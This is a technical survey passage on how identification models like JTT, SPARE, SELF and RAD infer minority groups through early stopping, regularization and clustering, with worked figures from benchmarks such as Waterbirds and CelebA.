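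Examples stay misclassified for a while after their loss peaks. With two classes, a model gets an example right once its loss drops below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. An image's loss can therefore fall most of the way from 4.6 to zero while the image stays in the error set.

The average loss on conflicting training examples can also rise while the model classifies more of them correctly. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) reports this for identification models trained with a loss function that encourages a network to ignore examples to whose correct label it assigns a low probability. The paper's proposed explanation is that the remaining errors became more extreme.

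In the simplified model of Fazla and Hashemi, the window opens as soon as training begins, and a classifier that followed the expected losses exactly would have a perfect error set. Real networks take time to fit even the majority, so stopping almost immediately doesn't work.

Minority examples can also leave the error set because the model learns the core feature. On a version of Colored MNIST with 5% conflicting images, the first model in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem* reached about 90% test accuracy after ten passes over the training data. It had to stop after one pass for its predictions to reflect colour rather than the digit.

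### Training errors under three regimes

In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues ran standard training in three ways: to convergence with default settings, with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and for a single pass through the data. Training accuracy came out as follows:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
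| Default | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Strong penalty | 97.6% | 35.7% | 95.7% | 40.4% |
| One pass | 86.2% | 7.1% | 91.3% | 14.2% |

Multiplying by the group sizes gives approximate error counts. This assumes that the worst group is the smallest one (waterbirds on land or blond men). The Waterbirds figures support the assumption, since 35.7% and 7.1% correspond to 20 and 4 images out of 56.

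| Training | Waterbirds: all errors | Waterbirds on land | Precision | CelebA: all errors | Blond men | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 of 56 | undefined | at most 80 | about 1 of 1,387 | unclear |
| Strong penalty | about 115 | 36 | 31% | about 7,000 | about 830 | 12% |
| One pass | about 662 | 52 | 8% | about 14,200 | about 1,190 | 8% |

The single pass's error set includes 16 more waterbirds on land than the strong penalty's, but also about 530 more images from other groups. Landbirds on water are the only other group with a mismatched background, and there are 184 of them, so at least 426 of the single pass's 662 errors must be on images where the background matches the bird.

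The totals for the single pass are probably too high, though. The same Waterbirds model classified 93.8% of test images correctly, with the groups weighted as in the training data, and a model rarely does better on new images than on its training images. The training figure is probably lower because it averages over the whole pass, including the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. An error set collected at the end of the pass, at 93.8% accuracy, would have about 300 images and a precision of about 17%.

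On MultiNLI, the short run of three passes left the worst group at 78.6% training accuracy, compared with 91.5% on average. After 20 passes, both figures were 99.9%. Even in the short run, the worst group's error rate was only about 2.5 times the average, which would have limited the precision of any error set.

### Tracking each group after every pass

The three regimes are snapshots of separate training runs. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, followed the errors through single runs, using two datasets with two shortcuts each:

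- **CelebA:** The task is to recognize smiling, and the shortcuts are gender and age.
- **UrbanCars:** The images combine a car, a background and a second object from different photographs. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and the shortcuts are the background and the second object.

Each training set had 8,000 images, and each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. Hu and colleagues trained two kinds of identification model for 30 passes and measured every group's error rate after each pass. One kind used standard training. The other was meant to rely more on the shortcut, so it used generalized cross-entropy, a loss function that gives more influence to examples whose correct label the model already considers likely.

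Error rates fell in all groups, including those that conflicted with one or both shortcuts, for both the standard model and the model trained with the special loss function. On CelebA, the standard model's error rate on conflicting training images was close to zero by the end of training.

Hu and colleagues also measured accuracy on new images:

| Test accuracy | CelebA, following | CelebA, conflicting | UrbanCars, following | UrbanCars, conflicting |
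|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.3% | 68.5% | 93.5% | 49.6% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 98.1% | 68.4% | 91.7% | 49.9% |

The standard CelebA model made almost no errors on the conflicting images in its training set but got nearly a third of new ones wrong, which suggests that it had memorized the training images.

The opposite failure occurred early in the runs. After one or two passes, the models had not fully learned the shortcuts and still misclassified a noticeable share of the images that followed both. If the two shortcuts are independent within each class, about 7,220 of the 8,000 images follow both, 760 conflict with one and 20 conflict with both. An 11% error rate on the first group would then produce about 794 errors, more than the 780 conflicting images in the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not good enough and designed a different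 way to train the first model.

They also ran JTT on both datasets without using group labels to select the best model. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.7% on the CelebA smiling task, compared with 36.0% for standard training. On UrbanCars it was 33.3%, compared with 19.2%. The small gain on CelebA could be due to an error set that had lost most of its minority examples, or to poorly chosen settings.

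### The composition of JTT's error set

Liu and colleagues tuned JTT with group labels, so its error sets show which examples a first model misclassifies when training stops at a favorable point. For Waterbirds, the set had about 257 images, including 49 waterbirds on land.

Each of the other groups' shares of the error set can be calculated from the group's enrichment, which is that share divided by the group's share of the training data. For example, waterbirds on water had an enrichment of 2.40 and make up 22.0% of the training data, so they made up about 53% of the error set.

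| Group | In the error set | Group size | Group's error rate | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 49 | 56 | 87.5% | 19% |
| Landbird on water | about 69 | 184 | 37% | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | about 136 | 1,057 | 13% | 53% |
| Landbird on land | about 4 | 3,498 | 0.1% | 1% |

With both minority groups combined, $m$ is about 49% and $e$ is about 3%, which gives a precision of 46%. But $e$ is an average over the majority, where the error rate was about a hundred times higher for waterbirds on water than for landbirds on land.

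JTT's first model trained for 60 passes, but this error set resembles the one estimated for the single pass in the 2019 experiments, which had 52 waterbirds on land among about 300 errors. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times smaller and batches half the size. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives about 0.045 for their model and 0.038 for the single pass. They also used the strong penalty. The number of passes alone is therefore a poor measure of how far training has gone.

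Enrichment also equals a group's error rate divided by the model's overall error rate, which makes it possible to estimate how many errors the first model made on the other datasets:

- **CelebA:** The error set had about 14,000 images. Blond women made up about three quarters of it and blond men 9%. Blond hair is the rarer label, and the model missed nearly half of the blond women.
- **CivilComments:** The overall error rate was about 11%. The model misclassified about 96% of the toxic comments that mentioned each identity, but at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones. Its error set was close to a list of the toxic comments.
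- **MultiNLI:** The model misclassified about 30% of the training data. The worst group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the data.

On CivilComments, JTT therefore mostly just gave the rarer class extra weight. This fits Liu and colleagues' remark that balancing the labels alone works about as well as group DRO on this dataset. On MultiNLI, the error set was large and only weakly related to the groups, and JTT's gain over standard training was 4.7 points, the smallest of the four datasets.

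### What the final model tolerates

The earlier tests on Waterbirds showed that the mix of groups in the error set matters more than the particular images. Exchanging images within groups lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, while removing the waterbirds on water lowered it by 6.

In further tests, Liu and colleagues replaced the shortcut-following images in the error set with random shortcut-following images, and worst-group accuracy fell substantially. This need not contradict the exchange result, because the replacement also changes the mix of groups. About 77% of shortcut-following images are landbirds on land, so a random draw of 140 would include about 107 of them, compared with 4 in the original set. Replacing the conflicting images with random conflicting ones changed the mix less and lowered that accuracy only slightly.

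One test used the true group labels to give extra weight to all shortcut-conflicting images and no others. Although this set has perfect recall and precision, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%.

The table suggests why by showing how often the background matches the bird in the final model's training data, counting repeated images. It assumes each selected image appears 100 times, the factor Liu and colleagues chose for JTT on Waterbirds.

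| Images given extra weight | Background matches bird | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 95% | 72.6% |
| JTT's error set | 61% | 86.7% |
| JTT's error set without waterbirds on water | 29% | 80.7% |
| All conflicting images and no others | 16% | 75.9% |

In the last two rows, the background predicts the wrong bird more often than the right one, so the shortcut has reversed. The precision formula counts the waterbirds on water in JTT's error set as false positives, but they help keep the background nearly uninformative. A smaller upweight factor might repair part of the damage. Liu and colleagues note that when they tested removing parts of the error set, they used a factor tuned for the full set.

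The set of all conflicting images has a different flaw on CelebA, where almost all the extra weight goes to women without blond hair, who are already the largest group in the dataset. The set contains 71,629 images of these women and 1,387 of blond men.

The final model can do worse when its error set changes often during training. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tested a version of JTT that regularly replaced the error set with the final model's current mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 passes and 72.1% with updates every 20. It was 86.8% with updates every 30 passes and 88.6% with updates every 50, about as good as with a fixed set. Frequent updates may hurt because the model soon fits the images with extra weight, which then drop out of the error set and lose that weight.

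### Signs of collapse without group labels

In practice, nobody can compute $m$ and $e$ without knowing the groups. The overall training error, $E = pm + (1-p)e$, needs no group labels, and it sets an upper limit on recall:

$$m \le \frac{E}{p}.$$

At 99% training accuracy, an error set can contain at most 20% of a minority that makes up 5% of the data. At 99.9%, it can contain at most 10% of a minority that makes up 1%. Training accuracy close to 100% is therefore a clear warning that the error set can miss most of a minority, and a rough guess at the minority's size is enough to check this. Lower accuracy does not guarantee a good error set, as the MultiNLI model with its 30% error rate shows.

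A shrinking error set is hard to interpret because it can be getting more or less useful. In the illustration at the start of this section, the set first shrinks from about 2,400 images to about 300, mostly because the model stops making mistakes on the majority, which makes the set more useful. It then shrinks to about 70 by losing minority images. An error set smaller than the expected number of minority examples in the data is a warning sign.

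The third sign is a gap between the error on training data and on held-out data with the same mix of groups. The default Waterbirds model of Sagawa and colleagues made no training errors but had a test error of 2.7% under the training mix. At that rate, it would make about 130 errors on new data the size of the training set. Their CelebA model made at most 80 training errors, but its test error of 5.2% corresponds to about 8,500 errors on new data the size of its training set.

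Some of this gap comes from ordinary difficult examples. After three passes on MultiNLI, average accuracy was 8.7 points higher on the training data than on the test data, although the model still misclassified about a fifth of the worst group's training examples. The average gap can also understate the problem. On Waterbirds, the average gap was 2.7 points, while the worst group's was 40. A group with 1% of the data can add at most one point to the average gap, even if the model has memorized every example in it.

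## How does early stopping preserve the errors, and when does it fail?

Early stopping ends the identification model's training after the model has learned the shortcut but before it has memorized individual examples. It requires no change to the model or the loss, but the right time to stop varies between datasets.

### What sets the width of the window

The window opens sooner when the shortcut is easy to learn. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyze a two-layer network whose inputs are the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a shortcut feature $v_s$ and noise. Early in training the network is almost linear, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily with the number of steps *t*:

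$$f_t(v_c) \approx \kappa t\, c\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad f_t(v_s) \approx \kappa t\, c\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

The class label $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $n_c$ is the number of training examples in that class. The counts $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ give the number of examples with shortcut value $s$ in class $c$ and in the other class, $c'$. The factor $\kappa$ is proportional to the learning rate. The model therefore comes to rely on the shortcut quickly when the shortcut is strong and occurs almost entirely in one class.

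The window closes when the network has trained on each example often enough to memorize it, which depends on the size of the dataset. The stopping times that Liu and colleagues chose for JTT in 2021 look very different when counted in passes, but less so when counted in examples processed:

| Dataset | Training examples | Passes | Updates | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 60 | about 4,500 | about 288,000 |
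| CelebA | 162,770 | 1 | about 1,300 | about 163,000 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 2 | about 12,900 | about 412,000 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the longer training on Waterbirds to the dataset's small size. On CelebA, the network learns the shortcut in a single pass, so it has little chance to memorize any image. On Waterbirds, it trains on every image 60 times before stopping. Memorization is therefore a greater risk with a small dataset.

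The 60 passes are also partly due to a very low learning rate of 0.00001. Yang and colleagues used a rate ten times higher on Waterbirds and could separate the groups after two passes.

Pretraining probably makes the window start sooner. The networks in the table were all pretrained on large collections of images or text. When Yang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, they used its outputs after eight passes through the data. They attribute the delay to the lack of pretraining, although the dataset was different too. Pretraining could also shorten the window, because a network that already has good features for birds may soon classify the minority correctly.

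### How much the stopping time matters

Liu and colleagues varied the first model's training on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 passes. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 passes and lower outside that range. In their main experiments, they considered only 40, 50 and 60 passes for Waterbirds, and one or two for the other datasets, so they had ruled out most of the bad choices before tuning began.

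Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues (2022), in *Just Mix Once*, counted the images in the Waterbirds error set at three stopping times and trained JTT's final model on each set:

| Passes | Conflicting images | Other images | Precision | Recall | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 107 | 290 | 27% | 44% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| 40 | 115 | 153 | 43% | 48% | 86.9% | 90.0% |
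| 60 | 110 | 128 | 46% | 46% | 86.7% | 90.3% |

Recall is nearly the same in all three rows. The set from 20 passes does badly because it contains almost twice as many majority images as the set from 40 passes. After 20 passes, the first model had not yet learned to classify the majority. Hu and colleagues found the same early failure in their *Echoes* experiments. The low average accuracy suggests that giving these majority images extra weight harmed the final model well beyond the smallest group.

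Giannone and colleagues ran a longer sweep that included later stopping points. Their own method also starts from an error set, but it trains the final model on blends of two images with the same label, one from inside the set and one from outside. Worst-group accuracy was 64.2% when the first model trained for 10 passes, 87.5% for 40 or 50 passes, and 81.3% for 100. Stopping much too early was worse than stopping much too late, at least with this method and the strong regularization taken from JTT.

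*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy peaks more sharply with stopping time for earlier methods that infer groups from training errors. Their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79% at the best stopping time and 68% without early stopping. In the same paper, group DRO reached 67.3% when its only groups were the two classes. Without early stopping, the inferred groups therefore improved accuracy very little over class labels alone, as one would expect when the error set is nearly empty.

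A dataset with two shortcuts may have no single good stopping time. On UrbanCars, Yang and colleagues ran JTT with a first model trained for either one pass or two, and measured how far accuracy dropped on images that broke a shortcut:

| First model | Unusual background | Unusual second object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 8.1 points | 13.3 points | 40.1 points |
| Two passes | 23.3 points | 5.3 points | 52.1 points |

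The extra pass made the final model rely less on the second object but more on the background. A likely reason is that the network learns the two shortcuts at different speeds, so its mistakes reveal different groups at different times.

### Clustering early outputs instead of counting mistakes

An example enters JTT's error set only if the model's output is on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, instead looks for separate clusters of outputs within each class:

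1. Train the first model for one or two passes.
2. Cluster the examples of each class by the model's outputs. A standard measure of how well separated the clusters are, the silhouette score, determines how many to use.
3. Train the final model on examples drawn with probability proportional to $(1/\text{cluster size})^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the silhouette score.

The Waterbirds group sizes show why this can find examples that looking for mistakes would miss. The table below applies the formulas above to those sizes, with waterbirds as $+1$ and landbirds as $-1$. It assumes the two features are equally strong and ignores noise and the network's general bias toward one class.

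| Group | From the bird | From the background | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.41 | Yes |
| Waterbird on land | +0.23 | −0.72 | −0.49 | No |
| Landbird on water | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.59 | Yes |
| Landbird on land | −0.77 | −0.72 | −1.49 | Yes |

The model misclassifies only the waterbirds on land, because landbirds are so common that it still classifies them correctly on water. But the two backgrounds are 0.90 apart within both classes, so clustering can find both minority groups. JTT's real error set had a similar imbalance between the two minority groups.

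Yang and colleagues prove that this separation holds for nearly all examples early in training. If every majority group has at least $K$ examples and every minority group at most $k$, the gap between them is proportional to $\|v_s\|^2(K-k)/n$, which must be large compared with the noise for the separation to hold. A second theorem covers a later stage, after the nearly linear phase has ended. With balanced classes and small minorities, the core feature's contribution to the output on majority examples is then at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-signal ratios of the shortcut and the core feature. The core feature therefore contributes very little if the shortcut is much less noisy.

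The proofs require more training examples than input dimensions. Waterbirds has 4,795 images, but a colour image at the usual size for a ResNet-50 has about 150,000 input values. The theorems therefore give a reason to try the method on such data, but they don't guarantee that it works.

It worked well in the 2024 experiments, which measured worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
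|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| JTT | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

The UrbanCars result is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports that SPARE's largest accuracy drop is 8.9 points, which would imply a worst-group accuracy of about 88%.

Better groups explain only part of SPARE's improvement over JTT. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with JTT's way of repeating examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%. About 3 points of the 8.5-point improvement therefore came from the groups, and the rest came from how SPARE samples them.

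CelebA gives a closer comparison of the two signals because SPARE inferred groups from its first model after one pass through the data, with the same learning rate and batch size that Liu and colleagues had chosen for JTT. JTT's inferred groups mostly followed hair colour (the label), while SPARE's mostly followed gender (the shortcut). However, SPARE used a stronger penalty on large weights and clustered the inputs to the network's last layer instead of the final outputs.

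On Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues used SPARE to look for an unlabeled shortcut. The clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as a result. The researchers then labeled the backgrounds by hand to compare methods. SPARE found 92.8% of the minority examples and JTT found 82.6%. SPARE also raised accuracy on the frog minority from 80.8% to 92.3%. The accuracies reported for this group are all multiples of 1/26, so it may contain only 26 test images, and the gain would then be three more images classified correctly.

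### Comparing models from before and after memorization

Comparing a fully trained network with an early-stopped copy can also help to find the minority. In selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), LaBonte and colleagues run both models on held-out data and select the 20, 100 or 500 examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. They then obtain class labels for these examples and finetune the last layer of the fully trained model on them.

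Their theorem explains why the two models should disagree more about minority examples. Suppose a model's score is

$$\hat f(x) = \alpha\,\phi_{\mathrm{core}}(x) + \beta\,\phi_{\mathrm{sp}}(x) + \text{other features},$$

and that training changes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but not their sum. If $\beta$ falls by 0.4, then $\alpha$ rises by 0.4. On a majority example the two features point the same way, so the changes cancel when the features are equally strong. On a minority example they point in opposite directions, so the score moves by 0.8 if each feature has size 1. The same holds if $\beta$ rises, so it doesn't matter which of the two models relies more on the shortcut.

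This is an advantage on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy falls during training. JTT assumes the opposite, that the early model is the one that does badly on the minority. They compared four ways of choosing the held-out examples in 2023:

| Examples chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
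| Fully trained model's mistakes | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Early-stopped model's mistakes | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement between the two | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Disagreement is the most consistent of the four, but the averages overstate the case for it. On CivilComments, it works far better than using mistakes but no better than random selection. On Waterbirds, the held-out images are split evenly between the backgrounds, so even random selection includes many minority examples. On MultiNLI, disagreement clearly beats random selection, but using mistakes works even better.

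SELF avoids memorization because neither model has trained on the held-out examples. Making the same comparison on the training data would add little to JTT. A network that has memorized its training set predicts every training label correctly, so the two models choose different classes on exactly the examples the early-stopped model gets wrong. Those examples are JTT's error set, which also depends on when the first model stopped training. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the other features, which would include memorized details, contribute equally to both models.

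### The need for group labels

JTT loses almost all of its advantage without group labels for tuning. When it was tuned for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, close to the 60.0% and 41.1% of standard training with default settings. The stopping time is probably not the only cause, because this tuning also changed the regularization and the upweight factor.

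A few group labels can be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, JTT reached 86.9%, about the same as with the full set. With a twentieth, which would contain about seven waterbirds on land, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set was enough. But someone has to know what the shortcut is to assign even a few group labels, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in practice.

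Pezeshki and colleagues object that needing such labels defeats the purpose of inferring groups, and that anyone who has them can use them more effectively. LaBonte and colleagues report results that support the second point. They used half of the validation set to retrain only the last layer of a standard network on equal numbers of examples from each group, and the other half to choose settings. Worst-group accuracy was 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA, higher than JTT's on both.

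SPARE and SELF reduce this dependence but don't remove it. For SPARE, Yang and colleagues chose between the first and second pass on the benchmarks by checking how well the clusters recovered the labeled validation groups. This takes much less computation than training a final model for every candidate, which is what JTT does. On Restricted ImageNet, they inspected the clusters by eye after two, four, six and eight passes. For SELF, LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to choose among models saved after 10%, 20% and 50% of training, though the method still worked well with only 1% of those labels.

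Selecting models by average accuracy remains a poor substitute in more recent work. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models selected this way relied heavily on shortcuts and did badly on minority groups in validation and test data. Many of them still classified every minority training example correctly, so their training errors could not have helped identify the minority groups.

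### Choosing a stopping time without group labels

One encouraging result from the sweep by Giannone and colleagues is that average accuracy would have picked a good stopping time for the first model. When they selected the final model by average accuracy, that average was highest, at 94.1%, with a first model trained for 50 passes. Worst-group accuracy was then 82.6%, almost the best of any stopping time under this rule, though about five points lower than when they selected the final model by worst-group accuracy.

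This is weak evidence that group labels are unnecessary. The experiment used only Waterbirds, and most of its other settings came from Liu and colleagues, who had used group labels to choose them. Giannone and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Another approach is to decide when to stop by tracking how the model's predictions on its training data change. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) does this for data with wrong labels. Models selected by its method, Label Wave, had higher test accuracy than those selected using a held-out validation set, across a range of validation set sizes and noise rates. The method might also work for identification models, since wrong labels and shortcut-conflicting examples are both exceptions that a network tends to fit late. But Label Wave is designed to maximize test accuracy, whereas an identification model should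 be as wrong as possible about the minority, so the best stopping time may differ.

Garg and colleagues have a label-free rule for a related decision, which is when to stop adding levels to their tree of easy and hard branches. They sort validation examples by the branch that the model assigns them to and take the lowest accuracy among these inferred groups. They keep a deeper tree only if this value is at least

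$$p^\star - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\mathrm{worst}}}},$$

where $p^\star$ is the best value so far and $n_{\mathrm{worst}}$ is the size of the worst inferred group. They report that the measure closely tracks true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. However, the first model's mistakes create the branches, so the rule cannot recover a minority that this model has already memorized. It also doesn't determine how long the first model should train.

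*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* avoids choosing when to stop by testing how easily blurring the images changes a fully trained model's predictions. The paper's preliminary results suggest that this signal is weaker earlier in training, so the method would benefit from training well past the point where JTT has to stop.

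## How does strong regularization preserve the errors, and when does it fail?

Regularization can keep the identification model from memorizing exceptions even when training runs to the end. The usual form is an $\ell_2$ penalty, also called weight decay, which adds the squared size of the network's weights to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ determines how much the loss must fall to justify larger weights. Learning the shortcut lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once, while memorizing one image lowers it only on that image, which contributes $1/n$ of the average loss.

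### What one memorized example costs

Suppose a training set has 5,000 examples, and all but one follow the shortcut. A simple model has a weight $s$ on the shortcut and a weight $m$ on a detail that appears only in the exception. If both features have size 1, the margin is $s$ on the majority and $m-s$ on the exception. With the logistic loss, training minimizes

$$\frac{4999}{5000}\log(1+e^{-s})+\frac{1}{5000}\log(1+e^{s-m})+\lambda(s^2+m^2).$$

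Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m=\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{m-s}}.$$

The second factor is less than 1, so $m$ can never exceed $1/(2\lambda n)$. The shortcut's weight has no such limit, because nearly the whole dataset contributes to it. Solving for both weights gives:

| $\lambda$ | Shortcut weight $s$ | Detail weight $m$ | Probability of correct label, majority | Probability of correct label, exception |
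|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10.0 | 12.0 | over 99% | 88% |
| 0.00001 | 8.1 | 7.2 | over 99% | 28% |
| 0.0001 | 6.5 | 1.0 | over 99% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.001 | 76% | 24% |

With $n = 4{,}795$ images, a single exception enters the error set once $\lambda$ exceeds about $1/(4n\ln n)$, or 0.000006. With 240 exceptions among the same number of images, as in Waterbirds, the threshold rises only to about 0.000014, because each exception needs its own detail weight.

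These values of $\lambda$ don't carry over to real networks. If the features were ten times larger, every value in the first column would be 100 times larger. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) also notes that batch normalization, which ResNets use, normalizes the magnitude of the weights in every layer but the last, so the calculation applies most directly to the last layer.

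### Penalties and learning rates in practice

The default penalty for a ResNet-50 is 0.0001, which lets the network fit all of Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues had to raise it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA to prevent a perfect fit. With these higher penalties, models trained the standard way misclassified about 60% of the worst group's training images.

JTT's identification models used the same two penalties, but with a very low learning rate and early stopping. Liu and colleagues tried three combinations on each image dataset:

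| Dataset | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0001, learning rate 0.001 | 0.1, learning rate 0.0001 | 1.0, learning rate 0.00001 |
| CelebA | 0.0001, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.01, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.1, learning rate 0.00001 |

Tuning selected the strong penalty for JTT and the weak one for standard training on both datasets. The strong penalty was paired only with the lowest learning rate, so these results can't show whether the penalty or the learning rate helped.

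*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) gives a better test of the penalty. It describes a first model trained with the same strong penalties, but at higher learning rates and without early stopping. The model trained for 300 passes on Waterbirds at a learning rate of 0.001, and for 50 passes on CelebA at 0.0001.

A rough calculation shows how different the two approaches are. In the usual implementation, each update shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the penalty, and the momentum setting of 0.9 makes this about ten times stronger. The last column shows how much of the starting weights would remain if the penalty were the only force acting on them:

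| First model | Learning rate | Penalty | Updates | Weights remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 0.00001 | 1.0 | about 4,500 | 64% |
| JTT, CelebA | 0.00001 | 0.1 | about 1,300 | 99% |
| *Correct-N-Contrast*, Waterbirds | 0.001 | 1.0 | about 11,400 | 0% |
| *Correct-N-Contrast*, CelebA | 0.0001 | 0.1 | about 63,600 | 0.2% |

On CelebA, JTT's first model trained too briefly for the penalty to affect it much, so the low learning rate and the single pass probably preserved nearly all of its errors. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, training was easily long enough for the penalty to have an effect.

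The final models in *Correct-N-Contrast* reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 83.8% and 81.5% for JTT in the same paper. A fully trained, strongly penalized model can therefore supply useful predictions. The improvement over JTT may not come from better predictions, though, because *Correct-N-Contrast* also uses a different second stage, which trains the network to represent two examples similarly when they share a label but the first model predicted different classes for them.

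The evidence for penalties comes mostly from image networks. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues compared a stronger penalty with no penalty for BERT, a pretrained language model, and found that worst-group accuracy was similar or worse with the penalty. They didn't examine error sets in that test, but JTT, which relies on them, also used no penalty on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, a toxic-comment dataset, *Correct-N-Contrast* trained its first model for only two passes through the data.

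### Linear models on fixed features

Another way to limit capacity is to train only a linear classifier on the features of an existing network. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues do this with a method called RAD in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024). They train a linear identification model with a heavy $\ell_1$ penalty, which grows with the absolute value of each weight instead of its square. They then train a second linear model with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. Both models use half of the validation set, which the underlying network has not trained on, so only the linear layer could memorize these examples.

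The linear model of memorization from earlier suggests why an $\ell_1$ penalty might work better here. Suppose an image's peculiar details have total length $r$, spread evenly over $N$ features. Raising the image's margin by $c$ then adds $c^2/r^2$ to the squared $\ell_2$ norm, however large $N$ is, but adds $c\sqrt{N}/r$ to the $\ell_1$ norm. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features before its last layer, so memorizing details spread over all of them adds about 45 times as much to the $\ell_1$ norm as memorizing details in a single feature, while using a shortcut concentrated in a few features still adds little.

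Stromberg and colleagues found that using $\ell_2$ instead of $\ell_1$ in the identification model lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments. It made almost no difference on Waterbirds or Colored MNIST. Changing the penalty in the final model instead lowered worst-group accuracy by at most 6.6 points on any of the four datasets.

Their other comparisons help to show where RAD's inferred groups matter:

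| Examples with extra weight | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 44.3% | 65.4% | 58.6% |
| Rarer classes | 91.4% | 73.9% | 65.1% | 81.5% |
| RAD's error set | 92.5% | 83.5% | 68.5% | 81.6% |
| Smaller groups, using true group labels | 90.9% | 86.1% | 74.3% | 81.1% |

The best evidence for RAD comes from CelebA, where it did almost 10 points better than class weights. On CivilComments, class weights did as well as RAD. Waterbirds is a weak test because the backgrounds in its validation set are balanced, so the linear models had no shortcut to learn from it. On MultiNLI, RAD closed only about a third of the gap between no extra weight and true group weights.

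RAD doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either. Its identification model trained for 60 passes on Waterbirds and six on the other datasets, with an initial learning rate of 0.00001 on the image datasets.

### Small networks

A network can also be too small to memorize much. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, tested this on all 45 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They added a shortcut, either a short coloured line or a faint noise pattern, to 30% of the training images in each class. The small network had one convolutional layer with four channels, followed by a classification layer. The large one was a ResNet-56.

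Dagaev and colleagues weighted each training image by $1-p$, where $p$ was the probability that the first network gave to the correct label. They then checked how well these weights separated images with the shortcut from those without it. For the coloured line, the small network's weights separated the images with 91.5% accuracy, and the large network's with 70.0%. Since 70% of the images had no shortcut, the large network's weights did no better than labelling every image as shortcut-free. This is probably because the large network fitted both kinds of images.

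The other 70% of images in this experiment lacked the shortcut, so there was no small group of examples that conflicted with it. The experiment shows that limited capacity can preserve a difference that a large network erases, but it doesn't show how well a small network would pick out 56 waterbirds on land.

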